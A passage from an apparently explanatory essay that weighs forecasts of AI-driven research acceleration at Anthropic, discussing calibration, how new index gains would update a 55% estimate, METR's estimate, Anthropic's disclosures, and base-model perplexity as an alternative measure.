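That is more movement than a well-calibrated forecaster would usually show, but most of it is not overreaction to news. The two falls came from repairing and replacing a model, and the rule assumes the model was right from the start. The rise in 2026 was mainly a response to evidence. A calibrated forecaster who gives something 10% should later reach 50% at most one time in five, because otherwise more than 10% of such events would happen. One such rise is therefore only weak evidence of poor calibration. The more likely fault is overconfidence in December 2025 that the research speed-up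 was small, when nobody had measured it well.

Later results should be able to move these forecasts back. Suppose someone now gives a lasting acceleration at Anthropic a 55% chance. With the slopes and scatter assumed at the start of this section, a gain of 14.5 index points over the next six months would raise that to 85%, and a gain of 7.5 would lower it to 21%. To tell whether AI caused any acceleration, outsiders would also need to know how staff, experiments and computing power grew over the same months.

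Anthropic may provide some of this. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions and promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it crossed the two-years-in-one threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

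thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and base models are measured before any further training. This measure doesn't require anyone to decide how much harder one benchmark task is than another, so it avoids the assumption that made METR's estimate range from 1.1 to 2.9. It also excludes gains from reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist thinks caused Anthropic's acceleration. If perplexity kept falling at its old pace while benchmark scores rose twice as fast, that explanation would become more likely.
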